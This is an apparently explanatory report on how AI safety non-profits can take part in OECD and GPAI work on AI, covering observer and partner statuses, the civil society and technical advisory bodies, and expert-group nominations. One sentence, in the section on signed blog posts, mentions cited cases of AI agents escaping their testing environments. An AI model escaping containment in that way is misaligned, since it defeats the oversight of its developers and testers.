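# How AI safety organisations take part in the OECD's AI work: observer status, expert groups and influence on policy

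## How the OECD makes AI policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. Governments use it to compare policies, look for answers to common problems and agree on standards, in fields from corporate governance to ageing populations. Its members include the United States, Canada, Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Japan, Korea, Australia and most European Union countries, but not China or India.

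The OECD has worked on artificial intelligence since 2016, when it held a foresight forum on AI. In May 2019 it adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles that drew on it. The OECD has built up reports, definitions, databases and a large network of outside experts around the Recommendation. Some of these experts come from private non-profit organisations that worry about serious harm from advanced AI. These organisations have no vote at the OECD, and the OECD passes no laws, so their reasons for taking part and what they can gain are not obvious.

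### Who decides, who drafts and who advises

The OECD's highest body is its Council, where ambassadors represent the member countries. Each member country has one vote, and the Council acts by mutual agreement. A member that abstains does not stop the others from acting. The European Commission takes part in the work but has no right to vote, according to the OECD's description of its membership.

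The Council leaves the detail to committees of government delegates. AI falls to the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), the successor of a committee on information and communications policy that the Council set up in 1982. In 2022 the DPC created a Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) to direct its work on AI. Its delegates are mainly the national officials in charge of AI policy at home, as the OECD explains on its page about the working party. They oversee analysis of national AI policies, measurement and foresight, and they help governments put the Recommendation into practice. (Documents from 2018 and 2019 use the abbreviation AIGO for something else, an informal group of more than 50 experts that prepared the ground for the Recommendation.)

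Delegates also have jobs in their ministries, so the OECD's staff, called the Secretariat, do most of the daily work. They organise the expert groups, prepare the meetings and draft most of the texts. For a non-profit, the Secretariat is therefore at least as important as the delegates, since the people who draft a text are often the first who need convincing.

The outside experts belong to the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which the committee agreed to create in July 2019 and which first met in early 2020. They are volunteers from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, and they work in groups on topics such as AI incidents or the long-term future of AI. Under the network's terms of reference, the groups are advisory and "not official bodies of the OECD", and they do not make official decisions or guidance. The Secretariat writes up their work and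 presents it to AIGO and the DPC.

Four stakeholder bodies take part in AIGO's meetings and nominate experts to the network, but governments make the decisions. The four are Business at OECD (BIAC), the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC).

### The merger with GPAI

Since July 2024 a second structure has overlapped with this one. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a separate initiative of France and Canada, launched in 2020 with fifteen founding members to bring AI researchers and policymakers together. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with the two countries that was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations over a replacement failed, and the members obtained a six-month extension. In March 2024 they could either keep GPAI's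 governance and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. They chose to combine. GPAI (2024) set out the new arrangement in a concept note that its Executive Council approved on 26 June, four days before the extension ended, and ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

The partnership had 44 member countries at the start: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore (OECD, 2024). It welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia at a ministerial meeting in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). Its members are now 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China is still not a member.

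GPAI's main working body is the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. It approves the work programme, admits new members and clears reports for publication. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business but takes no decisions. A GPAI Council of ministers sits above both. It has a different membership from the OECD Council and no power over OECD legal instruments. The plan was to merge ONE AI and GPAI's own experts into one community, which the OECD now says has over 500 people.

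All GPAI members take part "on equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. India therefore has the same say as the United States over a GPAI report. But only the OECD Council can change the Recommendation, and India has no vote there. An organisation that wants a sentence in a GPAI report needs the agreement of 46 governments and the EU, any of which can withhold consensus. If it wants a sentence in the Recommendation, the OECD's 38 member governments decide.

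### What the OECD publishes, and what each text is worth

A statement attributed to the OECD may come from a text that ministers adopted or from a blog post by three academics, and the difference matters a good deal when an organisation claims influence.

The OECD's highest-level instrument for AI policy is the Recommendation, which the DPC proposes and the OECD Council adopts. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, but members chose a Recommendation for AI. A Recommendation has no legal force. The OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), by the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, notes that no OECD legal instrument, even a binding one, carries sanctions, which leaves peer pressure and published comparisons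 between countries as the means of encouraging compliance.

Some formal rules support the peer pressure on countries to follow the AI Recommendation. The Council has instructed the DPC to report on its implementation within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the Recommendation. When Saudi Arabia did so, Al Riyadh Daily counted it among ten non-members that had, in *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. Countries must also adhere to the Recommendation to join GPAI.

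An approved report ranks well below this. Secretariat staff usually write it, and a body of governments then approves and "declassifies" it, which allows its public release. The approving body has varied. In March 2024, before the merger, the DPC cleared Perset and Aranda (2024), in which two members of the Secretariat defined what counts as an AI incident. GPAI approved the follow-up by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, on 13 December 2024. The DPC still approves papers too, and an OECD approval note shows that it cleared one in November 2025 together with the committee on industry and innovation. Approval means that governments were willing to see the report published under the organisation's name. It does not commit any of them to act on it, and reports are not among the five categories of legal instrument that the OECD recognises.

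Definitions and reporting frameworks have the same authority as the document that contains them. The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is part of the Recommendation, so updating it in 2023 required the DPC to approve new wording in October and the OECD Council to adopt it in November. The definition of an "AI incident" is in an approved report and has only that report's authority. The same is true of the common reporting framework, which lists 29 items of information to record about an incident. Seven of the items are "mandatory" for anyone who fills in a report under the framework, but no country has to use the framework. Perset and colleagues designed it to complement national reporting schemes, not replace them, and to serve as a basis for both voluntary and compulsory reporting. It would become compulsory only if a government wrote it into its own rules.

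Governments are less closely involved in databases. Under the concept note, the Secretariat drafts a proposal, the Steering Group and the Plenary comment on it before the database goes live, and the Secretariat then keeps the database up to date and reports back. The note mentions no vote on individual entries. For example, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator is a repository of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry for the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) came from a national contact point, and an OECD analyst updated it on the same day. Such an entry records only that something exists. Another database, the AI Incidents Monitor, collects incidents from news reports. A database's influence comes mostly from early decisions about what to count and under which headings.

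Signed blog posts come last. The OECD runs a blog, *The AI Wonk*, where experts write about current issues. On 4 December 2026 it published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé. They cited recent cases of AI agents escaping their testing environments, and argued that governments should build society's resilience even when they cannot estimate how likely a harm is. Many AI safety organisations would welcome that argument on an OECD website, but a disclaimer above the text attributes the opinions solely to the three authors, so the post carries only their authority.

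The concept note also provides for an intermediate "affiliated" GPAI brand for projects that experts run outside the official work programme. Members have three weeks to comment on a proposed project, and the partnership's budget does not fund these projects. A GPAI-like logo on a document therefore does not prove that the Plenary approved its contents.

### Why AI safety organisations come to a body that cannot legislate

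An AI safety organisation is a private non-profit body whose main aim is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. The term excludes AI developers, however much safety research they do, and government institutes such as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, despite its name. A member of that institute co-chaired the expert group behind the incident-reporting framework. The framework paper's acknowledgements also list people from two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society.

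These organisations could spend the same hours in Brussels or Washington, where the law is made. The best argument for spending them at the OECD is that other bodies adopt its wording. The standard example is the G20 principles of 2019. More recently, in September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution inviting states to align their AI strategies and regulatory frameworks with the OECD principles and the Council of Europe's own AI treaty (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*). Other bodies also use the OECD's data. The OECD's list of official bodies that cite its AI work includes the European Central Bank, whose chief economist used the OECD.AI Index, a scorecard of how far countries have implemented the Recommendation, in a speech in March 2026.

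Another attraction is that OECD guidance comes early, or "upstream of the policy development cycle" in the OECD's words, often as common frameworks and principles. A ministry that has to regulate AI incidents must first define an incident, and it may well prefer a definition that other governments have already accepted. A small non-profit that cannot send staff to 46 capitals can still have one person join an expert group that meets by video.

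This case has weak points. The Council of Europe text is an invitation, and was still a draft when the committee adopted it. The central bank's speech was about the euro area economy, not catastrophic risk. A list that the OECD compiles of its own citations will naturally show the successes. Consensus also favours wording that no government objects to, which may do little to restrain anyone. Safety is also only one of several priorities. The projects that ministers singled out for GPAI in February 2026 included work on AI agents and company reporting, but also investment data, a policy toolkit and AI in agriculture.

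Even where an OECD text clearly shaped a national rule, that would not show that a safety organisation had shaped the OECD text. A name in the acknowledgements is evidence that someone contributed, but not that their contribution changed the document. The two questions about these organisations are therefore which roles they can hold at the OECD and what effect those roles have.

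## What "observer" means at the OECD

Under the OECD's general rules on outside participation, a single non-governmental organisation (NGO) cannot become an observer to the OECD as a whole. The rules offer no status similar to the one available at the United Nations, which has had formal relations with civil society organisations through its Economic and Social Council since 1946. The OECD's rules on observers are for governments and intergovernmental organisations, and NGOs have a separate and weaker right of consultation. In the OECD's AI work, however, people use "observer" for a country, a stakeholder body or a single expert, and the three have quite different rights.

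### The rules on observers are rules for governments

Article 12 of the OECD Convention, the organisation's founding treaty, allows it to invite "non-member Governments or organisations" to take part in its activities, on terms that the OECD Council sets. The Council could therefore create a status for NGOs without amending the treaty.

The detailed rules are narrower. Rule 8 of the Rules of Procedure, which govern how the OECD's bodies meet and adopt texts, covers full participants from outside the membership, and Rule 9 covers observers. On its *Internal Rules and Regulations* page, the OECD says this part of the Rules concerns "the participation of non-member economies".

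"Observer" was once the OECD's usual term for a non-member government attending its meetings. Under the *Resolution of the Council concerning the Participation of Non-Member Economies* (1996), non-members were normally invited as observers and only exceptionally as full participants. An ad hoc observer came to one or more meetings, often as a trial. A regular observer had a standing invitation, usually for a year at a time, and contributed to the costs. Observers received the agenda and documents, had a seat if the member countries left room, and spoke when the chair invited them to. They could not put an item on the agenda or take part in decisions, and decisions did not bind them unless they expressly agreed. The Chair of the OECD Council could also close all or part of a meeting to them.

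The current rules use other words. In the Resolution on Partnerships, which the Council adopted in 2012 and last revised in July 2022, OECD (2022) calls a non-member that takes part in a committee a "Partner", and a Partner comes as an Invitee, a Participant or an Associate. The table sets out what each may do, with the 2024 fees that the OECD gives on its page about partnerships. (A committee's "bureau" is the small group of delegates that steers it.)

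| Status | Meetings | Speaking | Decisions | Annual fee for a committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitee | One at a time, without confidential items | At the chair's discretion | No part | None |
| Participant | All, without confidential items | May speak and propose agenda items | No part | €13,800 |
| Associate | All, except on matters such as the accession of new members | As a member does | Takes part, and may join the bureau | €65,800 or €26,000, as the committee chooses |

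A committee lists the Partners it wants in a Participation Plan, which goes through the External Relations Committee to the OECD Council for approval by mutual agreement. A would-be Partner can also apply on its own initiative, but the application fails if any member country objects within 15 days. Committees can invite the five "Key Partners" (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa) as Invitees or Participants without the Council's prior approval. The Digital Policy Committee (DPC) is on the OECD's list of bodies that take Partners, so it could invite China to a meeting about AI even though China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI.

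Discussions of legal instruments, such as the AI Recommendation, have an extra safeguard. Before the DPC can include a non-member as an Invitee, it must notify the External Relations Committee, where any member country can demand a debate.

In its own explanation, the OECD describes Partners as "countries and economies", so a think tank cannot be one. The Resolution's definition refers only to "non-Members", which could be read to include an NGO, but the rest of the text makes that reading very hard to defend. A committee choosing its Partners has to consider how their economic development affects OECD members. An Associate has to show commitment through its policies, adhere to the relevant legal instruments and supply statistics for the committee's databases. A non-profit has no economy and cannot adhere to a Recommendation.

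Intergovernmental organisations have also long held observer seats. In 2010, for example, the observers in the Economic Policy Committee were the Bank for International Settlements, the European Free Trade Association, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

### What business and trade unions obtained in 1962

NGOs come under a different text, a Decision that the OECD Council adopted in 1962. It rests on Rule 10 of the Rules of Procedure, not on the rules for observers. The preamble stresses consultation with "labour and management", and the conditions for full recognition suit large federations of employers and workers. As OECD (2010) reproduces them in a directory of its bodies, there are three:

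- The organisation has wide responsibilities in general economic matters or in a specific economic sector.
- It has affiliated bodies in all or most of the member countries.
- It substantially represents the non-governmental interests in its field.

The Secretary-General draws up a list of organisations that qualify, and the OECD Council approves it. An organisation on the list may exchange views with the OECD at special meetings, which either side can request. A Liaison Committee, chaired by the Secretary-General and open to all Council members, convenes these meetings. When invited, the organisation may speak at them or submit a memorandum. It may also receive general information, and some documents if the Secretary-General thinks them useful. Being on the list does not give an organisation a seat in the committees where delegates negotiate texts.

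Business and trade unions have held this position ever since. According to the OECD, the business committee, BIAC, was formed after the 1962 Decision with the "sole objective" of acting as interlocutor between the OECD and business. The trade union committee, TUAC, is older than the OECD. Trade unions founded it in 1948 to advise on the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

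The two bodies now get more than the Decision provides for. The OECD says both have an "institutional status" and holds yearly consultations between them and the Secretary-General and Council. It says most committees also deal with them regularly.

One of these consultations gives an idea of what the status offers. On 12 December 2016 a TUAC delegation met the Liaison Committee in Paris for three hours, in a meeting chaired by the Secretary-General, Angel Gurría. The OECD's record, *Consultation Meeting with Representatives of the Trade Union Advisory Committee* (2017), lists representatives of 34 member countries and the European Union, most of them ambassadors. Trade unionists argued for higher wages and public investment and criticised the OECD's optimism about the American economy, and OECD directors replied in person. Few non-profits get a meeting like that. But the meeting adopted no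 text, and Austria's ambassador suggested inviting BIAC and TUAC to some meetings of the OECD Council, which implies that they did not normally attend.

Civil society has no equivalent across the organisation, largely because of the conditions in 1962. Employers and workers already had national federations that an international committee could bring together. Environmental, privacy, consumer and development groups have no common federation, and no single body can plausibly claim to represent them all.

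The OECD began talking to such groups piecemeal. According to Global Policy Forum, a policy watchdog, it focused on business and labour for many years and widened its contacts only from the 1990s. NGOs lobbied mainly through its committees. In internet policy, according to the digital-rights group EFF, civil society organisations "fought for equal status" with BIAC and TUAC. They now have a recognised body, CSISAC, but its recognition covers only digital policy.

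An AI safety organisation would fall far short of the 1962 conditions. A typical one is a research or advocacy group with offices in a few cities, not a federation with affiliates in most of 38 countries. It represents only itself, and it seeks attention on the grounds that its staff understand the risks of advanced AI, but expertise is not among the conditions. Even a worldwide coalition of such groups would struggle to show that it "substantially represents" the non-governmental interests in AI, because software companies, unions and privacy campaigners have interests in AI too.

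The Decision does allow the OECD to keep any international NGO active in a relevant field informed of its work and, "in certain cases", to consult it on a given question. The Secretary-General first asks the chair of the OECD body concerned for an opinion. Governments may also bring representatives of national organisations to these consultations. This is the closest the general rules come to recognising an AI safety organisation in its own name, but each consultation is at the OECD's discretion and there is no standing invitation.

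### Recognition by a single committee

Some civil society networks have a firm place in one part of the OECD. The best example is OECD Watch, a network of more than 130 organisations in 55 countries that works on corporate accountability. Its place depends on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which cover subjects such as human rights, labour, the environment and bribery. Governments that adhere to the guidelines must set up offices called National Contact Points, which promote the guidelines and try to resolve complaints about companies.

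Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000), as revised in 2023, the Investment Committee "shall periodically invite" BIAC, TUAC and OECD Watch to give their views. The committee must also take account of those views, as appropriate, in its reports to the OECD Council. Because a Decision is legally binding, unlike a Recommendation, the committee has a legal duty to hear OECD Watch, a civil society network. According to OECD Watch, all three organisations can also ask the committee to clarify a disputed term in the guidelines and file a formal complaint against a National Contact Point that has not followed its procedures. Their formal status is not quite equal, since the Decision reserves the title "advisory bodies" for BIAC and TUAC.

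Such a status is valuable, but it does not give access to every discussion. In their *Joint statement* (2025), Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch asked the working party on responsible business conduct to invite them to "almost all" of its discussion items. They wanted four weeks to comment on drafts, because some past deadlines had been short and fallen over holidays. They also asked to see draft agendas six weeks before meetings and to have a say when delegates set priorities. Business lobbyists and their critics rarely make such requests together. These organisations are named in a Council Decision and still have to ask for time to read drafts, so a non-profit with no recognised place is unlikely to get much better treatment.

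The Development Assistance Committee, where donor governments coordinate aid policy, instead deals with a reference group of civil society organisations under a "Framework for Dialogue". *Towards meaningful civil society participation at the international level*, by the OECD analysts Bozzini and Pascual Dapena, studies 26 international mechanisms selected for good practice, and the framework is the only OECD arrangement among them. The OECD's environment committees and working parties include the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups. In all of these cases the recognised party is a network that gathers the views of many organisations. They are a precedent for recognising a network of AI safety organisations, but offer little precedent for recognising a single organisation.

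### Who is an observer in the AI work

The Partnerships Resolution governs how non-member countries take part in the DPC and its AI working party, AIGO. Delegates may still call such a country an observer from habit, but its rights depend on whether it is an Invitee, a Participant or an Associate. An Invitee may attend for only two agenda items, while an Associate helps to make decisions. According to the OECD, partner countries in the DPC nominate AIGO delegates and members of the expert network, as OECD members do. International organisations such as the Council of Europe and the Inter-American Development Bank have representatives in the network, where they advise but do not make decisions.

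None of these statuses gives a country a say in GPAI's consensus, which belongs to GPAI's own members.

Four stakeholder bodies can sit in the GPAI Plenary as observers: BIAC, TUAC, CSISAC and the technical community's ITAC. They can follow the governments' business and present their constituencies' views, but they cannot block text that every government accepts. The OECD says the same four bodies "participate" in AIGO rather than observe, but they have no more power over decisions there.

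Observer status in the Plenary belongs to the stakeholder body, not to its member organisations. A researcher from an AI safety organisation attending in CSISAC's delegation would represent CSISAC and would have to consider its other members' views. Some of those members may care far more about surveillance or discrimination than about loss of control over advanced AI.

An expert group can also have an individual as an observer, on terms specific to that group. The observer attends the group's meetings but has no seat in AIGO, the DPC or the Plenary. Full members of the group have no vote on OECD policy either, because expert groups only advise. Much of the value of observing lies in being present while the Secretariat is still working out what a report should cover.

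If an employee is an observer in an OECD expert group, the employer can fairly say so, but "observer at the OECD" would suggest a status that the organisation does not have. A reader who sees the phrase in a biography or funding application should ask which body it refers to and whether the seat belongs to the person, the employer or a network.

### How the Council of Europe did it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, is more open to individual organisations. Democracy Without Borders' *OECD paper explores good practices in global civil society engagement*, an article by Bozzini and Pascual Dapena, cites it as a body where accredited civil society organisations have "participatory status" in several official processes. The Open Government Partnership goes further still. According to the same article, civil society sits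 on its steering committee on equal terms with governments.

The Council of Europe also applied its more open approach to AI. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the AI treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, admitted individual NGOs as observers without requiring them to join a federation. They could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but could not vote. In early 2023 the states moved the negotiation of the text into a drafting group that was closed to the NGOs, so the NGOs could respond to a draft in plenary but could not attend when governments settled the wording.

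An NGO had a clearer formal status at the Council of Europe than it can get at the OECD, but it lost access at the stage where access mattered most. The OECD has no such status to give an AI safety organisation, but it may let one of the organisation's researchers into an expert group while the Secretariat is still preparing a text. The Council of Europe's model is better for an organisation that wants to say publicly that it took part. If the organisation mainly wants to change a definition, a seat in an expert group may well be more useful, provided that somebody in the Secretariat is willing to consider its suggestions.

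## Joining through the recognised civil society and technical bodies

An AI safety organisation that wants a standing place in the Digital Policy Committee (DPC) has to join a body that already has one, either the civil society council, CSISAC, or the internet technical committee, ITAC. These bodies date from 2008 and 2009, when the OECD's digital work was mostly about the internet, and their entry conditions still reflect that focus.

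### How civil society got its council

In 1998 the Public Voice Coalition, a network of civil society groups, held a symposium in Ottawa just before an OECD ministerial meeting on internet commerce. Civil society and labour groups asked the ministers for an advisory council like the ones business and the unions had. The OECD's Secretary-General backed the idea at a ministerial meeting in Seoul in June 2008. That December, according to EFF, the committee that preceded the DPC accepted the coalition's proposal for CSISAC and the technical community's proposal for ITAC.

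CSISAC's founders wanted a council for the whole OECD. CSISAC's *Reference Documents* (2016), which contain its charter and election rules, describe a plan for it to become a general "Civil Society Advisory Council" with the same standing as BIAC and TUAC. According to the documents, the OECD endorsed this plan at a forum in Cancún in June 2016. However, the OECD still lists CSISAC as a DPC body.

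### What an applicant has to sign

CSISAC admits individuals as well as organisations, and an applicant starts by writing to its liaison officer. Members must:

- endorse the Civil Society Seoul Declaration;
- demonstrate a commitment to the public interest;
- not represent any business, technical organisation, government entity or other institution that sets public policy.

The Declaration is a list of demands that civil society groups and trade unions put to the ministers in Seoul on 16 June 2008, two days before the ministers adopted a Seoul Declaration of their own. It asks governments to protect free expression, enforce privacy and consumer law, and oppose discrimination by network providers. It also opposes longer copyright terms and disconnecting people from the internet for alleged infringement, but it does not mention AI.

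Most AI safety organisations could probably sign this easily. One clause supports free and open software in public procurement, which might concern a group that wants limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models, but the clause covers what governments buy, not what developers may release. The more likely obstacle is that an organisation with a narrow purpose has to take a public position on copyright and net neutrality, which its staff may know little about.

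The charter does not explain how an applicant demonstrates commitment to the public interest, but a non-profit that publishes research or campaigns for safety rules should meet this requirement. The exclusion of technical organisations could be a bigger obstacle for a group of engineers who test AI models. However, the charter's examples are ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, and staff of the World Intellectual Property Organization. The exclusion therefore seems aimed at institutions that run or regulate part of the digital world, not at research groups.

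The third condition also concerns whom an applicant represents and does not mention funding. A grant from an AI company would not in itself break the rule, though other members might object to it. A coalition that includes companies would be harder to admit. Partnership on AI's *Public Policy* page, for example, lists staff of Microsoft and Apple on the non-profit's policy steering committee, alongside Karine Perset of the OECD Secretariat and Valeria Milanes, whose Argentine rights group ADC has had a seat on CSISAC's own committee. The charter does not stop a CSISAC member from working with companies in this way, but an organisation that spoke for those companies would breach it.

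### Who speaks for CSISAC

A Steering Committee of six to eight members runs the council and represents it at the OECD for two years at a time. The membership elects five members, who can appoint up to three more to balance regions, gender and expertise. The committee chooses the Liaison, who passes information between the OECD and the members but does not make decisions. Under the charter, the Liaison and one committee member should attend the DPC's meetings regularly.

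Ordinary members can also join a delegation. CSISAC (2019) announced a delegation of three, supported by its secretary, Suso Baleato, for the November 2019 meetings of the DPC, which then had an earlier name. Milanes and Marc Rotenberg, then head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in the United States, were on the Steering Committee. The third delegate, Carolina Botero of the Colombian group Fundación Karisma, was an ordinary member at the time. CSISAC also invited others working on the same topics to come forward.

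The Steering Committee decides whose travel to pay for. Its policy is to favour people who have a record on the issue, have helped write policy papers and have respected the OECD's confidentiality rules. A newcomer is unlikely to be the first choice because, according to the policy, the OECD "needs some continuity in representation". Representatives must read the OECD's papers, consult other members before the meeting and report back afterwards. This is a fair amount of work for a small organisation, and much of it concerns other people's priorities.

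The Steering Committee is important, but its seats are fairly easy to win. In the 2017 election, members cast 66 of a possible 135 ballots, and 25 votes were enough to win a seat, according to results on the page where CSISAC (2021) announced a later committee. In 2019 there was no vote because only five candidates stood for the five elected seats. If a dozen AI safety organisations had joined and backed one candidate in 2017, they could have supplied almost half the votes needed. They would have had to join before the election began, because CSISAC suspends new applications during an election.

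### The technical route

The OECD Council recognised ITAC in January 2009. ITAC's *Charter* limits membership to "Internet technical or research organizations". Members must support a memorandum that the internet's technical community addressed to the Seoul ministers, contribute to the "open Internet model", and show technical expertise and commitment to the public interest. They cannot take part in another advisory committee or have their own official relations with the OECD's committees. An AI safety organisation therefore has to choose between ITAC and CSISAC.

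ITAC evidently interprets the word "Internet" broadly enough that it need not exclude an AI group. In August 2026 ITAC's *Members* page listed 30 entries. Most were standards bodies, domain-name registries and research networks, but they also included the Brussels think tank Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the Project Liberty Institute, which works on responsible technology. None of these three is an AI safety organisation in the sense used here, but CEPS's membership shows that a policy institute can join.

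The best candidate for ITAC would be a research institute that evaluates AI models or helps write technical standards. It would still have to explain how it contributes to an open internet, which is probably the hardest condition for it to meet. A campaign group without technical staff would do better to apply to CSISAC.

ITAC is a looser body than CSISAC. According to ITAC's *Contact us* page, the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, coordinates the group. Each member names a contact point who can join a mailing list and occasional calls. The coordinator's duties include collecting working documents from the OECD's online system and circulating them to the group. CSISAC instead gives drafts to its Steering Committee first, and ordinary members depend on the committee to pass them on.

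AI is a sideline for most of ITAC's members. According to its home page, ITAC contributes mainly to OECD work on communications infrastructure and digital security. Its representatives in the AI work tend to come from the IEEE, a large engineering association that writes technical standards. An IEEE director held ITAC's seat in the 2018 expert group that prepared the AI Recommendation. Another IEEE director, Karen McCabe, now represents ITAC in the "GPAI Expert Community and Steering Committee", according to her OECD profile. A safety institute that joined ITAC would need either the IEEE's goodwill or something to offer that the IEEE's standards specialists lack.

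### What membership gives

Early access to drafts is probably the most useful benefit. Members of CSISAC's Steering Committee can read every draft that the OECD makes available to the DPC's delegates, provided they follow its disclosure rules. A safety researcher can still object to a definition at that stage.

Members can also contribute to joint comments and may be chosen for a delegation to the DPC or to its working party on AI, AIGO. Membership can also lead to a place in the expert groups, because stakeholder delegations renew or replace their nominees to the OECD's expert network each year. In September 2019, for example, CSISAC asked for civil society experts to join OECD groups on blockchain and on protecting children online. However, no member has a right to be nominated, and the coalition's established representatives may want the same places.

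Other opportunities depend more on the organisation itself than on its membership of a recognised body. The Project Liberty Institute reports that the OECD invited it to present a project on responsible AI investment to a session of member states, GPAI stakeholders and parliamentarians. The head of the OECD's AI division chaired the session. ITAC membership may have helped, but an institute working with investors might well have been invited anyway.

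Governments can also suspend the usual access when a subject is sensitive, as they did over the OECD's declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. According to CSISAC (2022), the drafting began as an open process, but the OECD shut civil society out after a single meeting in 2021. CSISAC then received one briefing, in the summer of 2022, and saw an unfinished text that worried it. It had no chance to comment on the final version and first read it when ministers published it in Gran Canaria in December 2022. Pam Dixon, a Steering Committee member, complained to the ministers in person during the adoption meeting, as described in the World Privacy Forum's *Statement regarding OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data*. (Dixon founded and runs the forum.)

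CSISAC accepted that talks involving intelligence agencies need some secrecy, but it objected that the OECD kept the text closed even after governments had agreed on it. This matters to AI safety organisations because the AI capabilities that worry them most, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, also interest intelligence agencies. If the OECD ever negotiates a text on those capabilities, CSISAC's members could be excluded again.

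### How active CSISAC is

No AI safety organisation held a seat on the Steering Committees announced in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The organisations that did were mostly digital-rights and privacy groups, such as EPIC, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). Some have worked on AI policy for years. For example, EPIC published a sourcebook of AI policy documents in 2019, and Dixon's World Privacy Forum studies AI governance. The committee results do not show whether any AI safety organisation is an ordinary member today.

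There is little public record of CSISAC's recent work. In September 2025, the newest item on its news page was a December 2021 announcement of the Steering Committee for 2022 and 2023. In August 2026, the latest event on its website was the 2016 Cancún forum. The OECD's *Suso Baleato* profile lists Baleato, the secretary who supported CSISAC's delegations in 2019, as a former participant in the expert network. The ministers' summary of GPAI's February 2026 meeting mentions "institutional stakeholders" but does not name them.

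The council may be active despite its neglected website, since much of its work is commenting on confidential drafts that outsiders don't see. The OECD also lists Dixon as co-chair of the civil society work in AIGO, a role she already held in 2023. Still, an organisation thinking of applying should ask the Liaison when members last elected a Steering Committee and who attended the last two AIGO meetings. If only one or two busy people attended, a new member with time to read drafts could be very welcome and have more influence than its size would suggest.

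### Speaking with one voice

CSISAC's charter requires the Steering Committee to consult members before it takes a position. But the committee has the "final say" on controversial issues, and the charter provides no way for a minority to attach a separate statement. ITAC's members try to reach consensus, but they can instead send the OECD a range of views and explain why they differ. Under its charter, ITAC does not speak for its members, who remain free to contribute on their own.

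The two bodies can disagree. In June 2011 a high-level OECD meeting issued a communiqué on principles for internet policy, even though CSISAC refused to support it. APC reported that CSISAC refused because it feared harm to free expression, privacy and innovation. NRO's *ITAC endorses OECD Communique on Internet Policy-Making*, a notice from the association of internet address registries, records that ITAC backed the text. A CSISAC member that also supported it would have belonged to a coalition that publicly opposed it.

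Privacy groups and AI safety organisations could argue together for many of the same AI policies. In 2017 a CSISAC task force asked G20 governments to identify everyone responsible for a digital product and to set rules for compensation when it fails. Many AI safety organisations want much the same for advanced models. Rotenberg called in 2019 for "red lines for certain AI applications", and some safety groups now use the same phrase. Both also have reason to want companies to disclose more about their systems and report incidents.

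CSISAC is a worse fit for the risks that set AI safety organisations apart. Its twelve listed goals include privacy, freedom of expression, net neutrality and cultural diversity, but none concerns accidents with advanced AI or loss of control over it. Other members could also oppose some safety proposals. Privacy campaigners, for instance, might see a rule that cloud companies must identify customers who train very large models as another form of surveillance. With a few members among more than a hundred, safety researchers would probably lose that argument.

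An AI safety organisation should therefore join CSISAC for the documents, the contacts and the chance of a nomination, but should not expect it to argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. To make that argument, the organisation needs a way to speak to the Secretariat directly. There was already one in the 2018 expert group. According to the OECD list of participants, Rotenberg and Baleato held CSISAC's seats, while Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, another civil society body, sat as an invited expert.

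## How experts are appointed to an AI group, and on what terms

Experts can still be invited directly, as Miailhe was to the 2018 expert group. The current rules for every expert group in the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) are in the network's terms of reference, which the OECD published on 17 July 2024. According to GPAI's concept note, the network had six groups in June 2024: AI risk and accountability, AI incidents, AI futures, data and privacy, computing and climate, and an AI index. Each nomination is for a particular group, so an organisation has to choose a group before it approaches anybody.

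### From a name to an invitation

A delegate from a government or stakeholder body usually emails the Secretariat, naming the group and describing the candidate's qualifications and experience. The Secretariat forwards the email to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the person. The OECD's terms set no deadline for their decision and do not require them to give reasons.

OECD member countries, the European Commission and the four stakeholder bodies (BIAC, TUAC, CSISAC and ITAC) can all nominate experts. A partner country can also nominate experts if the co-chairs and the Secretariat invite it to. When the Secretariat's AI staff run a group jointly with another OECD body, that body's delegates can nominate experts too. For a joint group on AI and health, for instance, health officials could nominate candidates, who would need to know both fields well.

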